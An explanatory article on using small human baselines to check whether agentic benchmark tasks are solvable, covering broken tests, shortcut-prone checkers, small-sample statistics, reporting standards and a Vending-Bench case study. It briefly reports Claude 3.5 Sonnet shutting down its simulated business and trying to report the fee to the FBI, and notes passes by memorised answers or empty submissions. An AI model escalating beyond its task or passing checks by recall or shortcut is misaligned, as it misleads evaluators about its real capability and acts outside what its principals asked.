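# Small human baselines for checking whether people can solve agentic benchmark tasks

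## What a small human baseline is and why benchmark builders run one

A human baseline is a record of how people perform on a benchmark's tasks, ideally under the same conditions and scoring as the AI systems being tested. For benchmarks of AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps instead of answering a single question, the baseline is often very small, with only one person or a handful attempting the tasks. The most basic reason to run one is to find out whether a person can do the tasks at all. If every AI system fails a task, the task may be hard, or it may be broken because a file is missing, a website has changed, the instructions leave out something the solver needs, or the marking rejects correct work. The AI systems score zero in all of these cases, so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the task is hard or broken.

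### Hidden checks, reference solutions and solvability

An *agentic benchmark* is a set of tasks that an AI system must complete by acting over many steps in an environment such as a terminal, a browser or a simulation. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, is a typical example. Each task gives the system a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, along with the project's code from before the fix. After the system changes the code, a program runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, as well as tests that confirm the rest of the software still works. These are *hidden checks*, which are tests or scoring rules that decide success and that the solver never sees. The original programmers' fix, which passes the checks, is the *reference solution* (software benchmarks often call it the gold patch).

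A task is *solvable* if a solver can complete it with the information, tools and time provided. A reference solution does not establish this, because its author may have known things that the task leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asks the solver to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original programmer's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the task text never mentions. The reference solution passes, but a programmer who repairs the tool without a function of that name gets an import error before the tests check what the repair does.

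Benchmarks can contain broken tasks even after expert screening. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed such screening in 2024, with three reviewers for each candidate. OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each one, and they found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. Because OpenAI selected tasks that a model kept failing, that percentage does not apply to the whole set, but it does mean that at least about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a further audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks there at roughly 30%. The revised edition, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the original 731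 tasks, though some of those had tests that were too lenient and were not impossible to solve.

Benchmarks of web browsing and desktop work have the same problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five such benchmarks. In 16 of the failures the checker had rejected acceptable work, and in 7 the task was broken. One task, from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, concerns the computer's battery percentage, but nobody could pass it on the virtual machine that the benchmark's builders released, because that machine contains no battery data.

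For Ivan Bercovich, a contributor to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the reviewer's question is whether agents failed because the task is hard or because it is unfair. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) considers a task solvable if someone who knows exactly what to do should be able to finish it within its time and resource limits. This is a weaker requirement than a stranger's success, and Bercovich partly compensates by requiring the reference solution to work from the same information as the agent. If the task is to diagnose a faulty system, for example, the solution should run commands that find the fault before it repairs anything. A solution that starts with the repair may depend on facts only the task's author had.

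A human baseline checks for the same problem by giving the task to someone who did not write it and has seen neither it nor its answer. If that person passes, the necessary information was available. A pass that relies on memory of the answer, whether by a model or by a person who has read the original fix, is not evidence that the task is solvable as posed. OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

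### Outcome validity and task validity

A human pass is only as reliable as the checks used to grade it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which was compiled from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks and applied in detail to ten. The checklist has two central requirements. *Outcome validity* means that passing the checks indicates success at the task. *Task validity* means that a task is solvable if and only if the solver has the capability the benchmark is meant to test.

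The "if and only if" sets two conditions for a valid task. Solvers with the capability must be able to finish, which rules out missing files and unstated requirements, and solvers without the capability must be unable to finish, which rules out shortcuts. A small human baseline provides evidence almost only about the first condition. When a skilled programmer completes a programming task, we learn that skill can be enough, but almost nothing about whether someone with no skill could also complete it.

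To detect shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues recommend running a trivial agent. Their best-known example comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with airline and retail tasks. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible. For example, when a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking, apply the airline's rules and refuse. The checks compare the final state of the database with the expected state and, on some tasks, look for required text in the reply. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, just as a correct refusal does. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, while a working agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 35%. The empty agent scored 6% on the retail tasks.

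If a person passed 38% of the airline tasks, that score could reflect real competence on some tasks or no work on any. To tell which, one would have to look at what the person did or compare their results with the empty agent's, task by task. A checker can also reject valid work, as in the 16 cases that Dong and colleagues found. A competent person would fail in such cases too, and a reader who saw only the score would attribute the failure to the person or to the difficulty of the task.

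UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has separate items for verifying that each task is solvable, providing an automatic solver that completes every task, reporting results from human experts or another non-AI baseline, and reporting results from trivial agents. In the detailed assessments, eight of the ten benchmarks earned the point for solvability. SWE-bench Verified earned it because every task comes from a real issue with a matching fix. OpenAI's audit shows that this is weak evidence, because for dozens of tasks the description does not lead to anything the tests will accept, even though a fix exists. OSWorld earned the point because human experts had verified each task, which is better evidence, though their verification missed the battery task.

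Six of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had a non-AI baseline, which suggests that such baselines are less rare in agentic benchmarks than *AppSci-Bench* (2026) claims when it cites the checklist. However, Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, and baselines may well be less common among the rest. Only one of the ten reported results from trivial agents.

### A baseline session, step by step

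The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. *Human Agent*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains how to use a component that lets a person take the model's place. The person gets the same task data, scorer and sandbox (an isolated Linux environment, or container, holding the task's files) as a model would.

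The organiser starts the evaluation with the usual command but names the human agent as the solver. Inspect builds the container and displays the instructions with a way to log in. In AISI's example, the task is a security exercise in which the solver looks for a secret string called the "flag". The participant opens a terminal inside the container, using a code editor or any terminal program, and finds the instructions and a small set of commands there. `task start` runs the clock, `task stop` pauses it, `task status` displays the time so far, and `task note` adds a remark to the record. A participant who believes the work is finished types `task submit` to hand in the answer, and the scorer marks it. No separate answer is necessary if the scorer reads files in the container. A participant who cannot finish types `task quit`.

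By default, the participant sees no scores while working. The organiser can turn on a `task score` command that returns the score a candidate answer would get, but this changes the task considerably because the participant can then try answers until one passes. If the model had no such command, the participant and the model are no longer doing the same task.

Preparing a human session can expose faults in a task before anyone attempts it. Inspect's human agent requires the task data to contain the full instructions. AISI warns that many existing tasks do not meet this requirement because their builders put some of the instructions in the software that prompts the model. AISI had to modify the security exercise in its own example because a person given only the stored task text would have had fewer instructions than the model.

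At the end, the organiser has the result of the hidden checks, the working time excluding pauses, any notes, and a recording of the terminal session. The organiser would use the recording to tell a real solution from a shortcut or a lucky guess, but it covers only the terminal, so it won't show a search in an outside browser. The organiser should also log separately when someone gives up. Inspect turns a quit into an empty answer, which the scorer will presumably mark wrong, so a table of scores alone doesn't distinguish someone who gave up from someone who confidently submitted a wrong answer. If a benchmark's checks accept an empty answer, as they do for many of τ-bench's airline tasks, giving up could even be scored as a success.

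Benchmark builders can use software to give people and AI systems the same container and scorer, but they still have to choose who to test. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, set out rules for choosing testers when it was buying tasks from outside authors. METR's *Quality Assurance* calls for one tester who is not the author, knows nothing about the solution beyond the task text, and has reasonable skill in the field, which for software means at least a few years of programming. The tester logs progress about every half hour and stops the timer for breaks and long-running programs. The purpose is to find impossible tasks and loopholes before the tasks are given to an AI system. Testers may use AI assistance if they document it, which is reasonable for finding faults but would make it harder to tell what people can do unaided.

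When a task is too long for a full run, METR accepts an expedited run, in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the container, describes an approach and may receive hints or partial solutions. This can reveal a missing file, but it doesn't show that anyone can get from the instructions to a passing answer.

### "Someone can do this" and "people do this at such a rate"

Builders use human baselines to support two different claims: that someone can do the task, and that people do it at a certain rate or in a certain time. One honest success is enough to show that the task is solvable, and it hardly matters who the person was, provided they had no inside knowledge. Estimating the *solve rate*, the share of a defined group who would complete the task under given conditions, requires a fair sample of that group and a count of both successes and failures. One person's success shows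 that the rate is above zero, but how far above has to be estimated using probability.

The procedure depends on the baseline's purpose. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld, two annotators independently complete every task and check that the instructions are solvable in the environment provided. The builders then revise or remove infeasible or ambiguous tasks. Because the annotators are only checking the tasks, they don't need to be representative of the public. To compare AI systems with people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. METR has collected evidence about both task quality and human performance. For an earlier set of tasks, it had people work through the highest-quality tasks in full to vet them, and separately used times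 from human attempts, where it had them, to rate difficulty.

A task can be solvable by one person and still be unfair to most. By the rule of thumb in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a task is unfair if most of five competent developers, given the instructions but not the tests, would write solutions that the tests reject. One of the five could still pass by happening to interpret the instructions as the tests require. A builder who had recruited only that developer would know that a person can pass, but would have no sign that the task is unfair. Builders should therefore report how many people took part, and who they were, alongside the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them,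 or else for an explanation of why there is no human comparison.

### Why the samples stay small

Human baselines for agentic tasks are expensive because they take many hours of skilled people's time. Dong and colleagues cite a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours for *OSWorld 2.0*, which has 108 tasks. At that pace, one person would need about 173 hours to do every task once, which is more than four full working weeks. Having twenty people attempt each task, still a modest sample for estimating a success rate, would take around 3,500 hours. These rough estimates are probably low, since a few very long tasks would raise the total without changing the median.

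Benchmark builders save time by having people attempt only a sample of the tasks, but they assign that sample in different ways. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark of household-device control, notes that human evaluation of agentic tasks is time-consuming. It sampled 400 episodes, about a quarter of the benchmark, and gave 200 to each of two participants. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, had seven participants work on 30 of its 130 tasks, with three different people on each. Three attempts at the same task give some indication of how much people vary, which the *OmniSmartHome* design cannot do because each sampled episode went to one person. Neither design checks the whole benchmark for solvability. Each task can have its own fault, such as a missing file or an unstated function name, so a person's success on one task does not show that an untried task can be solved.

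## What one person's passes, failures and times can show

In an invented example, a benchmark builder asks one software engineer, who has never seen the benchmark, to attempt ten of its tasks. Each task has twelve hidden checks, and a solver must pass them all for the task to count as solved. The engineer works in the same container as the AI systems and sees no scores. She may search the web but not use AI assistance, and she has no time limit. The table groups her results by outcome.

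| Task | Checks passed | Working time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 12 | 22 min | Pass |
| 2 | 12 of 12 | 35 min | Pass |
| 3 | 12 of 12 | 41 min | Pass |
| 4 | 12 of 12 | 48 min | Pass |
| 5 | 12 of 12 | 64 min | Pass |
| 6 | 12 of 12 | 90 min | Pass |
| 7 | 12 of 12 | 155 min | Pass |
| 8 | 11 of 12 | 75 min | Near-miss |
| 9 | 11 of 12 | 110 min | Near-miss |
| 10 | Nothing submitted | 180 min | Abandoned |

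The engineer solved 7 of the 10 tasks (70%) and passed 106 of the 120 checks (88%). Charting either figure as "human performance" next to the AI systems' scores would be misleading, because both figures come from one person and combine results that mean different things for solvability.

### Passes

One fair pass is enough to show that a task is solvable under the conditions in which the engineer worked. Task 7 took her 155 minutes, so if the AI systems get one hour, her pass doesn't show that anyone could solve it in that time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists the conditions that people and AI systems should share: the instructions (with any worked examples), the response format and the external tools.

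A pass is unfair if the answer has leaked or the participant wrote the task. *AppSci-Bench*, in which solvers build AI agents for business tasks, therefore excluded task authors from the baseline and denied participants access to the benchmark's repository. It also marked people's work by the same procedure as the AI system's.

Weak checks can also make a pass worthless. In τ-bench, for example, an agent passed some airline tasks by doing nothing. The builder can guard against this by running an empty submission through the same checks.

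Luck matters most when there are few possible answers. Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, gave thirty adults picture puzzles. One type shows a flat pattern that folds into a cube and asks which of six lettered faces lies opposite a marked one. A random guess is right one time in six. If five people guess, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (5/6)^5, or 60%, and with thirty people it is over 99%. Knowing that at least one person solved a task is therefore weaker evidence when more people try it, unless the benchmark builder also counts the failures. Lin counted them, and average accuracy on the cube puzzles was 80.8%, far above what guessing would produce. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, two puzzle benchmarks, require at least two solvers for every task, which makes it less likely that a task is included because of a lucky guess.

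An engineer can pass a task partly by luck in how she reads an instruction, even though random guessing won't produce a working program. Suppose task 3 asks for "the latest version" of each document, which could mean the most recent date or the highest version number, and the checks accept only the most recent date. If she goes by date without noticing the other reading, she passes, and even her notes won't show that the instruction was ambiguous.

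### Near-misses

The engineer passed eleven of twelve checks on tasks 8 and 9. This shows that a solution can satisfy those eleven checks together, but it doesn't show whether any solution can satisfy all twelve, so the tasks may still be unsolvable.

Two checks can each be easy to pass but impossible to pass together. Suppose a task asks for a program that tidies a customer list. One check requires the output to contain every original record unchanged, and another requires that no two records share an email address. If two records in the original list have the same address, a program can pass either check but not both. One participant might fail only the first check and another only the second. Their combined results would show that people had passed every check, even though nobody could pass the task.

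To find the cause, the builder can first rerun the checks on the reference solution. If it fails, the fault is in the checks or the environment. If it passes, one solution can satisfy all twelve checks, but it may rely on something the engineer was never told. The builder should then identify the requirement behind the failed check, look for it in the materials the engineer had, and compare her work with it by hand.

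On task 8, for example, the instructions require dates in the form 2026-03-04, and the engineer wrote "4 March 2026" in one column. The requirement was stated, so the mistake is hers. On task 9, the instructions call for "a column with the total in euros". She named the column `total`, but the check requires `total_eur`. Her work follows the instructions, and the task has the same kind of fault as the one whose hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`. The builder can either add the name to the instructions or make the check accept any sensible name. Sometimes the work meets a clearly stated requirement and still fails because the check is wrong, perhaps because it compares decimal amounts to the last digit.

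Some cases are harder to judge because competent people meet many requirements without being told. An engineer, for example, shouldn't need to be told not to delete the user's other files. The instructions can reasonably leave out a requirement if most of the five competent developers in the rule of thumb would meet it unprompted.

The builder can also tell the engineer in plain words which requirement she missed and let her revise her work. If the revised version passes all twelve checks, a person can solve the task once the instructions include that information. The revision is not a first attempt, so the builder should record it separately from the seven passes. Someone new to the task has to try it to confirm that the corrected instructions work.

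### Abandoned tasks

The engineer gave up on task 10 after three hours. If 30% of engineers like her could solve it, one chosen at random would fail with probability 0.70, and three would all fail about a third of the time (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34), even though the task is solvable.

More failures would suggest that few people can do the task but could not show that nobody can. In an experiment for the web-search benchmark *VeriWeb* (2025), five people with 12 minutes per task completed none of the tasks they tried, even though human annotators had produced all of the answers. To show that a task is impossible, the builder has to find the obstacle, such as a missing file or two contradictory checks.

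People also fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a solver can use actions to give others particular beliefs. It screened participants with two simple tasks and warns that those who failed may have misunderstood the interface or had an unsuitable device. *AppSci-Bench* reduced one such risk by letting participants test whether their program was connected correctly to the marking system.

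A person's score also depends on effort. For *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people recruited online explored small simulated worlds and answered problems about them, with 20 attempts at each problem. Their scores varied widely despite attention checks, often because of effort rather than ability. The researchers therefore used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the human result, to represent an engaged participant. A builder with one participant can't make this correction because there are no other attempts to compare with hers.

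The engineer's reason for stopping is therefore the most useful evidence about task 10. If she wrote in her notes that she couldn't find a database password anywhere in the container, the builder has a specific fault to look for. The builder learns very little about the task if she wrote that she was tired and had other work to do.

### Solve rates from one to five people

To estimate a solve rate, the builder has to define a group, such as engineers with at least three years' experience, and treat the participant as a random draw from it. If p is the share of the group who would solve task 1, the probability that the participant passes is also p. A pass is likely if p is 90%, but it would also happen four times in ten if p were 40%, and one time in ten if p were 10%.

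A confidence interval is the range of values of p reasonably compatible with the result. The usual exact interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every value of p that an equal-tailed binomial test does not reject (Thulin, 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). For a 95% interval, the test allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

If n people attempt the task independently and each has probability p of passing, the probability that all of them pass is p^n. When everyone passes, the lower limit of the interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/n). The upper limit is 100%, because everyone would also pass if p were 100%. When everyone fails, the same reasoning applied to failures gives an interval from 0% to 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

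| People | 95% interval if all pass | 95% interval if none pass | Probability that none pass if the solve rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 0% to 97.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 15.8% to 100% | 0% to 84.2% | 49% |
| 3 | 29.2% to 100% | 0% to 70.8% | 34% |
| 4 | 39.8% to 100% | 0% to 60.2% | 24% |
| 5 | 47.8% to 100% | 0% to 52.2% | 17% |

One pass rules out very little. Even if five out of five people pass, the share of the group who can do the task could still be slightly under half. If two people try and only one passes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 98.7%, which is little better than having no data. The 95% means that if many builders ran such studies and calculated their intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

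The Wald interval, the formula in most introductory textbooks, doesn't work here. It estimates uncertainty from the observed mix of passes and failures, so when everyone passes, it gives 100% plus or minus zero, even if only one person attempted the task.

Some critics consider exact intervals too wide. Lewis and Sauro (2006) report in *When 100% Really Isn't 100%* that in small usability tests, with 5 to 15 participants, exact 95% intervals contained the true completion rate about 99% of the time. They usually prefer the adjusted Wald interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary passes and failures to the data. For five passes out of five, it runs from 59.9% to 100%, with a lower limit 12 percentage points above the exact one.

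With one participant, however, the adjusted interval is risky. The same formula gives a lower limit of about 22% for one pass out of one. If the true rate is just below that, about one participant in five will pass, and each of those passes will give an interval that misses the true rate. The interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average across all possible rates, but only about 78% of the time when the rate is just below 22%. A builder who doesn't know the rate in advance is better off with the exact interval.

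For a perfect score, Lewis and Sauro also recommend estimating the solve rate with Laplace's method instead of using 100%. The method adds one to the number of passes and two to the number of attempts, so five out of five becomes 6/7, or 85.7%, and one out of one becomes 2/3, or 67%. It assumes that every solve rate was equally likely before anyone tried the task, and with one participant that assumption affects the estimate as much as the data do.

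Estimating the share of people who can solve a task precisely requires far more participants. If half the group can solve it, a confidence interval about 20 percentage points wide requires about 106 participants by Thulin's approximation. The hypothetical engineer averaged 82 minutes per task, and at that pace 106 attempts at a single task would take about 145 hours.

None of these intervals accounts for bias in how participants were chosen. The builder's former colleague may know conventions that other engineers don't, but the intervals are calculated as if she had been chosen at random. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* describes its human baseline as representing online participants who succeeded on a basic task, rather than people in general, because the researchers admitted only people who had passed the screening tasks.

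### Seven tasks are not seven people

The engineer passed seven of the ten tasks, or 70%, and the exact 95% interval for that rate is 34.8% to 93.3%. If the builder had drawn the ten tasks at random from a large pool, this interval would estimate the share of the pool that this particular engineer can solve. Even then, it would not be a range for human performance, because it would not measure how other engineers perform.

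One engineer's results on ten tasks all depend on the same knowledge, habits and patience. Suppose all ten tasks involve a build tool that half the engineers in a group know well. Those who know it solve 90% of the tasks and the others solve 30%, so the group average is 60%. If ten engineers attempted one task each, they would solve about six between them, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. If one engineer attempted all ten, she would probably solve about nine or three, depending on whether she knew the tool, and the standard deviation of her score would be about 3.2 tasks.

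Her ten attempts would then give the builder about as much information about the group average as one attempt each by 2.3 randomly chosen engineers. If she attempted a thousand tasks, this would rise only to about 2.7. The extra tasks would measure her own ability more precisely, but the builder would still have no information about the half of the group she isn't in.

Lin's analysis of the StateSight puzzles accounts for this problem by calculating the human intervals from thirty people's individual accuracies. Each person answered 20 puzzles of each type, but Lin did not treat the resulting 600 answers per type as independent.

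Spreading the tasks across more people makes the overall human score less dependent on one person's ability, but it still leaves little evidence about each task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, each participant completed 15 tasks, and each item in the dataset had one human attempt. The interval for a single item's pass rate is therefore still 2.5% to 100% after a pass, or 0% to 97.5% after a failure. The same intervals apply to the invented session, where the builder has one attempt per task, with seven passes and three failures.

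### Completion times

The engineer finished task 4 in 48 minutes. The builder might want to know how close this is to the median time for engineers who could complete the task. That depends on how much people's times vary, which one time can't show.

Task times usually have a long tail, because a few people take much longer than the rest. A common assumption is that times are log-normal, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The worked examples in Lewis and Sauro (2017) convert raw times to logarithms and calculate a confidence interval around the median.

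In UX Magazine's *A New Formula for Quantitative UX Decision Making*, twelve people who had rented a car online before each reserved one on the same website, taking between 74 and 347 seconds. The standard deviation of the natural logarithms of their times is about 0.42. People probably differ more on long programming tasks than on this simple one, because long tasks allow more approaches and wrong turns, so we assume a standard deviation of 0.7 for them. This assumption implies that about two thirds of people finish within a factor of two of the median, since e^0.7 is about 2.

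In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The logarithm of one person's time therefore has a 95% chance of lying within 1.96 × 0.7, or 1.37, of the logarithm of the median. Because e^1.37 is about 3.9, one time gives an estimate of the median that is only accurate to within a factor of about 3.9 in either direction. For task 4, the 95% interval for the median runs from 12 minutes to a little over three hours. The factor would be 2.3 if the standard deviation were 0.42, as for the car rentals, and 7.1 if it were 1.0.

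The builder can't check the assumption with a single time, because a standard deviation measures how far values lie from their average, and a single value is its own average. A second engineer's time makes the calculation possible, but the estimate is still very imprecise. If that engineer takes 80 minutes and the builder estimates the spread from the two times alone, the correct multiplier is 12.7 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval for the median runs from about 2 minutes to more than 26 hours. With so few people, any useful statement about typical times has to rely on an estimate of the spread from another source.

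The engineer's times on the other tasks don't solve the problem, because they also depend on both the length of the tasks and her speed. If she works twice as fast as the median engineer, all of her times will underestimate the median engineer's, and adding them up won't correct the error. Leaving out the unfinished tasks also makes the times look shorter. The median of her seven successful times is 48 minutes, but the median across all ten tasks would be at least 70 minutes. METR's task times have the same bias because they count only successes.

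### What to report

A reader can judge a small baseline only if the builder says how it was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists what to report about human baselines, and the list works for other subjects too. The table applies this list to the invented session, with some more invented details.

| What STREAM asks for | What the builder could report |
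|---|---|
| Number of participants and their qualifications | One software engineer with six years' experience |
| Recruitment and likely sources of bias | A former colleague of the builder, who may share the builder's conventions |
| Results, with a measure of uncertainty | Seven of ten tasks passed; one attempt per task, so the interval for each passed task is 2.5% to 100% |
| Differences from the AI test | The AI systems had one hour per task and attempted the whole benchmark |
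| Time allowed and resources | No time limit; web search but no AI assistance |
| Incentives and time spent | A fixed hourly rate with no bonus; 82 minutes per task on average |
| Problems during testing | One task abandoned after 180 minutes; one check required an unstated column name |

Of these items, STREAM requires at least the number of participants, their qualifications, their results, the time allowed and the resources. A report needs the rest for full credit. STREAM warns that small samples give noisy estimates, and recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance. It also warns that unmotivated participants produce an artificially low baseline, which can make an AI model look more dangerous than it is. In a solvability check, poor motivation could lead the builder to discard sound tasks.

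Differences between the human and AI tests are easy to overlook. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three AI developers' reports from spring 2025. All three reports covered versions of a test on troubleshooting virology experiments, but Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the human scores that the other two gave. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the Gemini results to show how much they help a reader. But they point out that the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to select every correct answer rather than just one. This difference in format can have a large effect. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to choose one answer and 44% when it had to find them all, although the questions also differed slightly.

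STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a complete report can still describe a poor baseline. Builders of agentic benchmarks should also report details that STREAM doesn't specifically request, including the result for each task, the checks that failed on each near-miss, why the participant abandoned a task, and whether they had seen the task or its answer before.

They should also say what the baseline is for, as Lin does for the StateSight puzzles. The thirty adults were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and Lin states that their purpose is to test whether the puzzles are interpretable under the stated rules, not to estimate ability in the population. On the hardest type of puzzle, which involves counting connected regions in a grid, the participants averaged 64.3%. That is good evidence that people can understand and solve these puzzles, but it doesn't show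 that adults in general would score about 64%, and recruiting thirty more volunteers in the same way wouldn't change that.

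## Vending-Bench: one participant for five hours

In Vending-Bench, an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for weeks or months of simulated time. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, released it in February 2025 with a human baseline of one person. Vending-Bench has no pass mark, so the participant's only result was an amount of money, whereas the invented engineer either passed or failed each task.

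*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a vending machine business whose jobs are simple but hard to keep up for long. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them, and a language model writes their replies using real information about each company. Goods arrive in a storage room a few days after an order. The agent then instructs a second AI agent, which stands in for a human helper, to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.

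Once a day, a program calculates how much customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall as the price rises. The program adjusts the result for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, then adds random noise.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, any money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

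For the human baseline, one person took the model's place for five hours, writing messages and choosing tools in a chat interface. The participant had no prior knowledge of the task and, like the models, had to work it out from the instructions and the simulation's responses. The table compares the participant's result with those of the two best models, both now long out of date.

| Early 2025 results | Human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini |
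|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean net worth | $844.05 | $2,217.93 | $906.86 |
| Lowest net worth | $844.05 | $476.00 | $369.05 |
| Mean units sold | 344 | 1,560 | 831 |
| Mean days until sales stopped | 67 (still selling at the end) | 102 | 86 |

### What the human run supports

The run shows that a newcomer can understand the task and make a profit. The participant gained $344.05 after paying about $134 in fees, whereas someone who did nothing for 67 days would have paid the same fees and ended with $366. To sell 344 items, the participant had to find a supplier, order and receive goods, stock the machine and set workable prices, so all of those steps are possible.

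This is useful because the models often failed at the same step. They received an email with a delivery date, tried to stock the machine that morning, and got an error because the goods would not arrive until later that day. In its shortest run, Sonnet then declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. The participant's sales and the models' own successful runs show that deliveries worked, which someone who saw only the failed runs might doubt.

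The human run does not support ranking people above the models on reliability. Backlund and Petersson compare everyone's worst run, and the human comes first with $844.05. They caution that each model had five chances to do badly and the person had only one. If Sonnet had played a sixth time under the same conditions, each of its six runs would be equally likely to be the worst, so the sixth would have a 5/6 (83%) chance of beating the worst of the first five. A single run will therefore usually look good in this comparison even if the player is no more reliable.

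Comparing the human run with each model run separately is fairer. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. The participant therefore beat at least two of Sonnet's runs and at least one of o3-mini's, but this does not show that the participant was the most reliable player.

### Would people's results vary less?

In their introduction, Backlund and Petersson treat it as known that a person's results would vary less than the models'. Later they acknowledge that they can't compare variances with a single human sample. They still expect human variance to be much lower, because every model went bankrupt in some runs, while the participant, when asked, thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played.

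The participant's opinion is weak evidence, because it is one person's forecast about themselves after a run that went well. "Bankrupt" is also a loose description of what happened to the models. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, only $24 less than it started with, so its problem was that it had stopped trading rather than run out of money.

The delivery error is a better argument. A person who finds the storage room empty will probably look again later, which would avoid the most common cause of a very low score. So plausibly fewer people than models would fail completely, but people could still differ widely in how much they earn. The participant negotiated prices, tried a wide variety of products and looked up sales statistics but, unlike Sonnet, did not notice that sales were better on certain days. Someone who noticed the pattern, or who never negotiated, might have earned a very different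 amount.

Having the same person repeat the run wouldn't give a variance directly comparable to the models' either. A model starts each run with no memory of the last one, but a person who plays again already knows how deliveries work and which products sell. More first attempts would require new participants, and the spread in results would then include differences between people as well as luck within a run.

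### The five-hour limit

The human run ended after five hours, while the models could continue until they had used 2,000 messages. The participant gained about $5.14 per simulated day and spent about four and a half minutes on each day. At that rate, they would have passed o3-mini's mean after 13 more simulated days, or roughly another hour of work. The time limit could therefore easily explain why the human ranks below o3-mini in the table.

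This explanation cannot account for a lead as large as Sonnet's. If the participant's net worth had kept growing at the same rate, they would have needed about 268 more simulated days, or 20 more hours of play, to reach Sonnet's mean. Their rate might have improved, since the 67 days include the slow start before the first delivery, but Sonnet also sold about three times as many items per day until its sales stopped.

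The limit also affects the comparison of how long sales lasted. The participant was still selling when the run ended, so sales lasted for 100% of it, against an average of 82.2% for Sonnet. But Sonnet's sales continued until day 102 on average, well past the day the human run ended, and nobody knows whether the participant would have kept selling that long.

The size of Sonnet's lead over the human depends on whether unsold stock is counted. Sonnet was far ahead on net worth partly because it accumulated stock, which the score values at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson found that the human had roughly as much cash in hand as Sonnet.

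### Solvability without a pass mark

When a benchmark has an open-ended score, its builder has to define what counts as solving the task before checking whether people can solve it. Solving it could mean staying in business, ending with more than $500, or ending with $5,000, and a person might be able to do the first two but not the third. The human run shows that someone can reach any target up to $844.05 within 67 simulated days, but not whether anyone can reach a higher one.

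Model scores are enough to prove that the simulation allows a profit. Sonnet's mean was $2,217.93, so at least one of its runs must have reached that amount. The human run adds evidence that a person can make a profit from the same instructions.

A high score can also come from a weakness in the simulation, just as an agent can pass a task with a fixed answer because the check accepts bad work. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) warn in *CEO-BENCH*, which simulates a software start-up, that the language model playing Vending-Bench's suppliers can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. An agent that gets cheap stock this way shows that the score can be reached, but not that good management would reach it.

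Faults that make a task harder are also less visible when the task is open-ended. Suppose a bug made one delivery in five disappear. If passing required every delivery to arrive, nobody would pass, and the builder would have a reason to investigate. In an open-ended business, everyone would earn less, but a human score of $844.05 would still look respectable.

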